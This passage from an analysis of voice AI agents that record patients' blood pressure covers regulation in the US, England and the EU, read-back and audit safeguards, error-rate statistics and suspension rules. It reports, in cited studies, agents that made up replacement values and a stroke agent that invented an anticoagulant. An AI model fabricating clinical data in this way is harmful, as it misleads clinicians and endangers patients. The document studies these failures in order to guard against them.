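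The pilot covers prescribing, a more autonomous task than collecting a reading, but starting with full review suits both. A clinic could have nurses check every entry from a new voice agent until they had seen enough, then switch to audits. The nurses would need the cuff reading as well as the transcript for each check.

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and colleagues, 2025) suggests making such arrangements permanent by licensing clinical AI somewhat as states license doctors. An AI system would have to demonstrate its knowledge, work under supervision at first, and keep to a defined scope of practice. A board could discipline it. The FDA's proposed competency assessment also borrows from medical training, but it would still evaluate AI as a device. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a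 state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it.

A licence is attractive for software that can talk about anything, because a scope of practice would limit what the software may do when a patient asks an unexpected question. Device law starts from what the maker intends a product to do. A licensing board could also act on complaints over many years, which suits a product that keeps changing.

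Licensing agents would differ from licensing doctors in other ways. A doctor's skills change little in the month after an exam, but an update can change an agent overnight. One fault in an agent can also affect thousands of calls in a day, whereas a careless doctor may harm dozens of patients before a board acts. Suspending the agent's licence in response would stop the service for every clinic that used it. To license agents, boards would need engineers as well as physicians.

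A licence would also do little to prevent misheard readings, since an agent could answer questions about hypertension correctly and still confuse "fifty" with "fifteen". It might weaken review, because a hospital could claim that a licensed AI system was responsible for its own entries and could authenticate them. The word "person" in the federal record rule is a good reason to resist that argument.

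### England and the European Union

In England, two NHS safety standards apply to health software. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to identify hazards and show how it controls them, and DCB0160 requires the same of the organisation that uses the product. For a voice agent, recording a lower blood pressure than the patient said should rank among the main hazards. These standards cover the recording step, which American device law may not cover.

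NHS England also published guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. It expects clinicians to review and correct a scribe's output before relying on it. It also says that software that summarises with generative AI is likely to be a medical device, while software that only transcribes may not be. An NHS trust that applied the same review step to a voice agent's calls would have to give the nurse something to check the entry against.

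The European Union's Medical Device Regulation makes a distinction similar to the FDA's. Software that only stores or transmits data is generally not a device. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, which requires an assessment by an independent body. An agent that flags high readings for treatment decisions would probably fall into this class, while one that only files them might not.

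The EU's AI Act builds on that classification. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment. Its maker must then design it to keep automatic logs and allow human oversight. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, override it, and stay alert to automation bias. These design duties do not require a nurse to approve every reading. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

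In Europe, the AI Act's duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine took effect in August 2026. Europeans also have a right that HIPAA lacks, because the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct errors without delay. If an agent records a wrong value of 115 and nobody alters it, the entry can satisfy HIPAA's integrity rule, but in Europe it is inaccurate personal data from the moment the agent files it.

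### Which rules require a human to review an entry?

None of the American rules clearly requires a clinician to check a blood pressure reading before a voice agent files it. The hospital rule comes closest, but a signature after filing can satisfy it.

| Rule or guidance | What it governs | Must a human review the entry? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Software that judges readings or advises patients | No general duty, although decision support must let a clinician review its basis to escape regulation |
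| 42 CFR 482.24 | Entries in hospital records | Yes, someone must authenticate them, but this can happen after filing |
| HIPAA | Security, disclosure and correction of health information | No |
| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes | Yes for diagnostic use; doubtful if the agent only records a number |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Calls with an artificial voice | No |
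| California AB 3030 | AI-generated clinical communications to patients | No, but reviewing a communication first removes the duty to disclose AI |
| Medicare remote monitoring codes | Payment for automatically uploaded readings | Not each reading, and spoken readings don't qualify |
| Medicare code 99474 | Payment for self-reported blood pressure | Not each reading, but the practice must use the average in a treatment plan |
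| HEDIS blood pressure measure | Quality scores | Apparently not |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Hospitals' use of AI (voluntary) | No specific duty; recommends continued monitoring |
| Federation of State Medical Boards | Physicians' conduct (advisory) | No specific duty; the physician remains responsible |
| Utah pilot | AI prescription renewals | Yes, for the first 250 renewals in each drug class |
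| NHS England scribe guidance | AI scribes in England | Yes, but written for scribes |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI, with duties for medical devices from August 2028 | Human oversight of the system, but not review of every entry |

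## What safeguards should a voice agent meet before it writes to a chart?

The rules leave so much open that a health system has to set most of its own conditions for write-back, with no tested standard to copy. In 2023, the LF AI & Data Foundation published an early list of 13 requirements for voice software in remote monitoring, including billing codes, single sign-on, patient consent and alerts to clinicians. The software must also recognize patients' speech accurately in their own language or dialect, but the list doesn't require an accuracy test, read-back or audit.

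*Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) proposes stricter conditions. Clinicians would decide in advance which failures are critical, and any one of them could block deployment, even if the agent's average score is high. In Hussein's invented example, a Somali-language agent that calls patients after surgery does well on average but misses a warning sign. Hussein describes the framework as an untested proposal.

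### Tests before the agent files anything

Before a clinic lets a voice agent write to charts, it should find out how often the agent gets a number wrong. The clinic can have the agent call real patients, keep the resulting entries out of the chart, and compare each one with a photograph of the monitor. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) calls this "silent deployment". It costs extra because nurses still have to collect readings in the usual way, but it prevents a number the agent misheard from reaching a doctor. With patients' consent, the clinic can also keep the recordings and photographs to test later versions of the agent.

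The clinic should report the results by language, age and accent, because an average can hide poor results for one group. Suppose the agent gets 0.2% of readings wrong for 900 patients and 3.2% wrong for the other 100. The overall error rate is 0.5%, which looks acceptable.

Voice agents can perform much better with some speakers than with others. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested agents built on models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, using simulated callers with five voices. In the three systems compared by voice, success rates were 15 to 28 percentage points lower for the worst voice than for the best. No system checked more carefully with the voice it handled worst.

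A patient's wording, as well as the sound of their speech, can affect a model's accuracy. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) tested language models on patients' accounts of their illness and reports that one small model's accuracy was 66.8% with the baseline wording and 52.4% with other patients' ways of speaking. Having the model first extract the facts, with instructions to preserve every number and symptom, cut the gap from 14.3 percentage points to 5.3.

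These results are good reasons to test each group separately, although nobody seems to have shown that clinics that do so have fewer wrong entries. If the agent fails for one group, the clinic can offer those patients another option, such as typing their readings or talking to a nurse.

### Safeguards during the call

The identity check is meant to keep one person's reading out of another's chart. Kayser reports Amazon's claim that automated checks free about 630 staff hours a week at UC San Diego Health, but doesn't report how often the software verified the wrong person. A husband trying to help can give his wife's name and date of birth, so the agent should also ask who is speaking and whose blood pressure was measured, though this advice is based on reasoning alone.

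The evidence for read-back is better. Ray and Barres gave agents 200 tasks, each a short call to collect missing details such as a name, date or telephone number. They ran every task under normal conditions, with heavy noise, and with frequent interruptions. When the agents could decide for themselves when to check a value, they got the details exactly right under all three conditions in 14% to 41% of tasks. When they were instructed to ask for the value, spell it or read it back, correct any errors and confirm it, they succeeded in 37% to 54% of tasks. The procedure added 21 to 28 seconds per call.

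Even with the procedure, the best system failed almost half the tasks under at least one condition. Noticing a problem often wasn't enough to fix it. Among agents that chose when to check, only 24% to 37% of the wrong values they checked ended up correct. These agents often kept the wrong value or made up a replacement.

The test didn't include blood pressure, so these figures aren't error rates for it. Difficulty varied by the type of information, and drug names were far harder than dates. The simulated callers also spelled accurately and couldn't mishear the agent, as a patient might, and the test covered only English. Ray works for Sierra, which sells AI agents.

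A clinic should therefore require the agent to read every blood pressure back digit by digit, not only when it judges itself unsure. If the patient says the number is wrong, she could enter it on her phone's keypad, which avoids speech recognition, because repeating it aloud may produce the same mistake. The keypad step is based on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

A repeat measurement can catch errors that confirmation misses, such as a number the patient read from an old result. The agent should ask for one when a value is impossible or far above or below the patient's recent readings. In the earlier example, a recorded fall from 151 to 115 would prompt a second measurement, and the patient would probably report something near 150. The agent should then keep both values and send them to a nurse. No trial has tested this safeguard either, and it won't help a patient whose earlier readings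 are also wrong.

Urgent symptoms need a person's attention, whatever the patient's blood pressure. Cadence, a remote monitoring company, has an agent that calls when a device reading is out of range, asks about symptoms, and either resolves the alert under a protocol or transfers the patient to a nurse, with nurses on duty day and night. ElevenLabs' *behind the agent reaching at risk patients when minutes matter*, which promotes a webinar by the vendor, reports that the agent handled 250,000 calls in seven months and cut the time to reach patients by 97%. The vendor gives no figure for missed emergencies. A clinic without nurses at night could schedule its calls for hours when someone can take a transfer.

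The rule for escalation can be separate from the language model. Dora, a telephone agent in the English NHS, calls patients after cataract surgery and asks about symptoms such as pain and flashing lights. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* reports that a fixed algorithm turns the answers into a pass or fail, which a clinician reviews. A planned trial will use a language model for the conversation but keep the algorithm. Clinicians can read and test such a rule in advance, but its results still depend on the agent understanding the answers.

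*Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* cites a study in which the voice agent Dora identified 94% of the patients who needed further management and correctly cleared 86% of the others. This is better evidence than most voice agents have, but Dora still missed 6 in every 100 patients who needed more care. The study was about eyes, so its figures wouldn't apply to chest pain or dizziness.

Hippocratic AI also uses separate checks. Mukherjee and colleagues describe more than 30 specialised models that assist the one talking to the patient with tasks such as verifying identity, checking vital signs and deciding when to escalate. By the company's own measurement, escalation errors fell from 7.4% with the main model alone to 0.07% with the full system.

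### Safeguards at write-back

The agent's account should be able to write only to named fields, such as systolic pressure, diastolic pressure, time of measurement and answers to set questions about symptoms, so that it cannot add a diagnosis or change the drug list. *Voice-guided Orchestrated Intelligence for Clinical Evaluation (VOICE)* (2025) gives some indirect support. In ten simulated stroke assessments, a voice agent recorded the blood glucose correctly every time but got the history of anticoagulant use fully right in only eight. In one case, it invented an anticoagulant after the user mentioned a diabetes drug. Restricting the fields would keep an invented drug out of the drug list, but it would not prevent a wrong number in a permitted field.

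New entries should have preliminary status, so that nobody mistakes an unchecked reading for a verified one. *MDwAIstScheduler* (2026) describes a similar design for doctors, in which a wearable device turns a spoken blood pressure into a draft and nothing enters the record until the physician signs. If other software, such as the trend graph or quality report, treats preliminary and final readings alike, a falsely normal reading can do the same harm as it would without the status. No study seems to have tested whether the status changes what clinicians do.

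An AI label and the agent's version number help staff trace a fault, and a link to the audio lets a reviewer check what the patient said. These benefits are inferred. The link also reduces patient privacy. The doctors' device avoids this loss of privacy because its audio never leaves the device, but a nurse reviewing a voice agent's call needs the recording.

After writing an entry, the software should also read it back from the chart to confirm that the intended value is in the right patient's record. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a similar check for appointments, in which software queries the scheduling system after a booking and repairs any mismatch during the call. They report booking error rates of 13.7% for the main model alone and 0.1% with the full system. Reading back a chart entry would catch a failed or misdirected write, but not a misheard number.

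The clinic can also send the recorded reading to the patient through the portal so she can check it against her monitor. This is cheap, but no trial has tested it either, and it won't help patients who never open the portal.

### Deadlines, audits and error reports

Each entry that needs review should have a deadline based on how soon someone might use it. If a doctor will adjust a dose on Thursday, a review the following Monday is too late. Poursoltan and colleagues ask whether reviewers find errors "while corrective action remains possible", which is a better test than the average review time. Overdue entries should go to another clinician and must not become final automatically. The heart failure trials don't show how fast review needs to be, so setting exact deadlines requires judgment.

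Clinicians and patients also need an easy way to report a wrong entry, and someone at the clinic has to check for similar errors. Reports will miss most falsely normal readings, so the clinic must regularly audit randomly chosen entries, including ones that look normal. *Think FAST* describes trained reviewers who continuously check a weight-loss chatbot's conversations and escalate clinical risks. It shows that a company can run such a programme, but it doesn't show that the programme prevents harm.

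Auditors also make mistakes, so a second person should settle any disagreement between an auditor and the agent, ideally by checking a photograph of the monitor. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which an AI system and human staff extracted quality data from charts. When the two disagreed, the staff were wrong nearly half the time.

### How many clean entries are enough?

If a share p of all entries is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen entries contain no error is

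(1 − p)^n

If 1% of entries contain errors, the chance of finding none in 300 entries is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A clinic that finds no errors in 300 entries can therefore be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of entries checked.

| Entries checked, with no errors | Highest plausible error rate | Errors possible in 10,000 entries |
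|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 98 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The stroke agent's ten correct glucose values are thus compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. A trial of AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, provides stronger evidence. Clinicians monitored its 98 conversations with patients before primary care appointments, and TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that they didn't need to stop any for safety. The true share of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as 3%.

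One error in 300 entries raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. The calculation also assumes auditors can recognise every error, which they can't do from transcripts alone.

Only patients whose blood pressure is really high can have a falsely normal reading, so not all 300 entries in the sample are useful for finding this error. If a third of the sampled patients have high pressure, the clinic has checked only about 100 relevant entries. Even if it finds no errors in them, up to 3% of patients with high pressure could still have a falsely normal reading. The clinic can lower this limit by sampling more entries from patients whose earlier readings were high. A language group with 30 entries in the sample also needs extra checks, because its error rate could be almost 10% even if the clinic finds no errors in those entries.

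### Why an update restarts the count

A clean audit is evidence only about the version that made the entries. Suppose a clinic finds no errors in 250 entries, the vendor replaces the speech recogniser, and the next 50 entries are also clean. Combining all 300 gives an upper limit of 1% on the error rate, but the first 250 came from a recogniser that is no longer in use. The 50 entries from the new one give an upper limit of 5.8%. A clinic that audits ten entries a day needs 30 days to reach 300, so if the vendor updates the software monthly, each result would be out of date by the time the audit finished.

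Replaying the stored recordings to the new version is faster, and the clinic can do it before any patient hears the update. But a recording can't respond to a changed question or read-back, so the clinic still needs live checks. It should also play each recording several times. When Ray and Barres ran one system three times under normal conditions, its overall success rate stayed between 74.5% and 77.0%. But of the 200 tasks, it succeeded every time on only 103, failed every time on 11, and had mixed results on the other 86.

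Participants in PHTI's workshop discussed a lighter approach. For example, a company would validate its method for adjusting doses once and could then update the underlying model without a full resubmission, while continuing to monitor it. This makes sense for a dosing formula that stays the same when the model around it changes, but less so for a new speech recogniser, which can change how often 150 is transcribed as 115. A new greeting probably doesn't need another 300 checks, but the vendor has to tell the clinic exactly what it changed.

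### When should the clinic suspend the agent?

Poursoltan and colleagues list pausing and decommissioning an AI system among a health system's options, but they set no numerical trigger. No deployed voice agent programme seems to have published one either. A clinic could start with rules like these, which rest on reasoning:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| The agent files a reading in the wrong patient's chart or fails to pass on an urgent symptom | Stop calls by that version the same day and check its other calls |
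| An audit of 300 entries finds two or more wrong readings | Stop write-back and send new readings to nurses as drafts |
| The vendor changes the recogniser or extraction step without notice | Return to drafts until the new version passes its tests |
| Staff repeatedly miss review deadlines | Reduce the number of calls until they catch up |

The two-error rule would usually catch a bad agent. An audit of 300 entries would trigger it 98% of the time if the true error rate is 2%, and only about 4% of the time if the rate is 0.1%. But at 0.5%, the chance is 44%, so an agent the clinic considers acceptable could spend much of the year suspended. The clinic could check another 300 entries before deciding whether to suspend the agent, while nurses review new readings.

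A named person at the clinic should be able to suspend the agent without asking the vendor. The clinic also needs a plan for contacting the patients the agent was calling, because staff may hesitate to suspend it if those patients would then get no calls.

### Should a clinician review every entry?

People who want universal review argue that an unreviewed entry has no accountable author. A clinician who signs an entry accepts responsibility for the reading and can notice if it doesn't fit the patient. Patients seem to want review too. In *Patient- and Caregiver-Informed Considerations for the Design and Implementation*, a study of AI decision support, most participants said safe use required human oversight. Some would think less of a clinician who relied too heavily on AI.

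A large programme could pay nurses to review every blood pressure reading its voice agent collects. Cadence's 250,000 calls in seven months come to about 1,200 a day. If each produced one reading and a nurse spent 30 seconds on it, reviewing them all would take about ten hours a day. PHTI's workshop report says human review "is not scalable for each autonomous action", and gives every message from a mental health chatbot as an example. This objection is weaker for blood pressure readings because they are much shorter.

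It is less clear that those ten hours would be well spent. If 1% of the entries were wrong and the nurses caught 30% of the errors, about the rate in the portal-message simulation, they would catch three or four a day, each taking nearly three hours of work. They might help patients more by calling people whose readings had fallen unexpectedly. Hammond argues in *recognizing the risks of speech to text in medicine* that a human in the loop must play "a substantive role", and a nurse who clicks through 1,200 numbers without hearing any audio hardly does.

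Critics of universal review also want to compare AI with the care patients get now. PHTI's participants felt strongly about this, and according to the report, only about half of patients receive the care that guidelines recommend. The participants compared medical AI to self-driving cars, which people expect to be nearly perfect even though human drivers are not. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients whom nobody calls, and 300 have high blood pressure. An agent that reaches them all and records 2% of the high readings as normal would still find 294 of the 300, while the clinic would find none without the calls.

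That is a strong argument for having the agent, but not for leaving out safeguards, because the clinic can also choose an agent with a good read-back and regular audits. The six patients with falsely normal readings may be worse off than before, because their care gaps now look closed. Under Hussein's approach, such a failure could be decisive, whereas a comparison of totals would count it as a small loss. PHTI's participants also didn't want to rely on totals alone. One remarked that "cars cannot be sold without seatbelts", and the participants called for minimum safety floors.

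If nurses already call these patients, the clinic has to compare the agent with them. Nurses also mishear numbers, but there seems to be no published figure for how often. The clinic could measure their error rate with the same photographs it uses to test the agent.

### Risk tiers and earned autonomy

Risk-tiered review is a compromise in which clinicians check every entry that could do serious harm and only a sample of the rest. It builds on frameworks such as the one by Adams and colleagues, which would also require stronger evidence for riskier uses, including randomised trials for agents that recommend treatment. For blood pressure, a nurse might review every reading from patients whose dose had just changed, but only one in 20 from patients with years of stable results.

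The hard part is assigning the tiers. If the clinic sorts entries by the recorded number, a falsely normal reading goes into the low-risk tier. Sorting by what the clinic already knows about the patient and how it will use the reading is safer. This can still fail, because a reading collected for a quality report may influence a prescription months later. The chart could require a review before a doctor relies on a preliminary value.

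Dora's use in the Netherlands shows that review tiers might save a lot of work, but little evidence may support them. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* reports that Dora accurately identified 36 patients (41.4%) as having no clinical concerns a week after surgery. The researchers suggest that such patients could go without a callback. But in a sample this small, even if all 36 classifications were right, up to 8% of similar ones could be wrong.

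The other compromise is to reduce review as the agent proves reliable. Nurses would review every entry at first, then only a sample after enough results without errors, as in Utah's prescription pilot. The clinic would base the amount of review on results from its own patients. PHTI's participants compared this approach to the training of junior doctors, who work with less supervision as they prove competent.

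The comparison with junior doctors no longer holds when the software changes, because the clinic may have come to trust a different agent from the one now making the calls. An agent can also build a good record with easy patients and then move on to harder ones. PHTI's participants disagreed about whether to start with low-risk patients, for whom mistakes matter less, or high-risk patients, who have more to gain. Either way, the clinic should start a new count when it extends the calls to a different group.

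Poursoltan and colleagues add that human review may be the right permanent arrangement, and that more automation isn't always the goal. For example, a small clinic with 20 calls a week would need 15 weeks to collect 300 entries, while a nurse could review each week's 20 in ten minutes.
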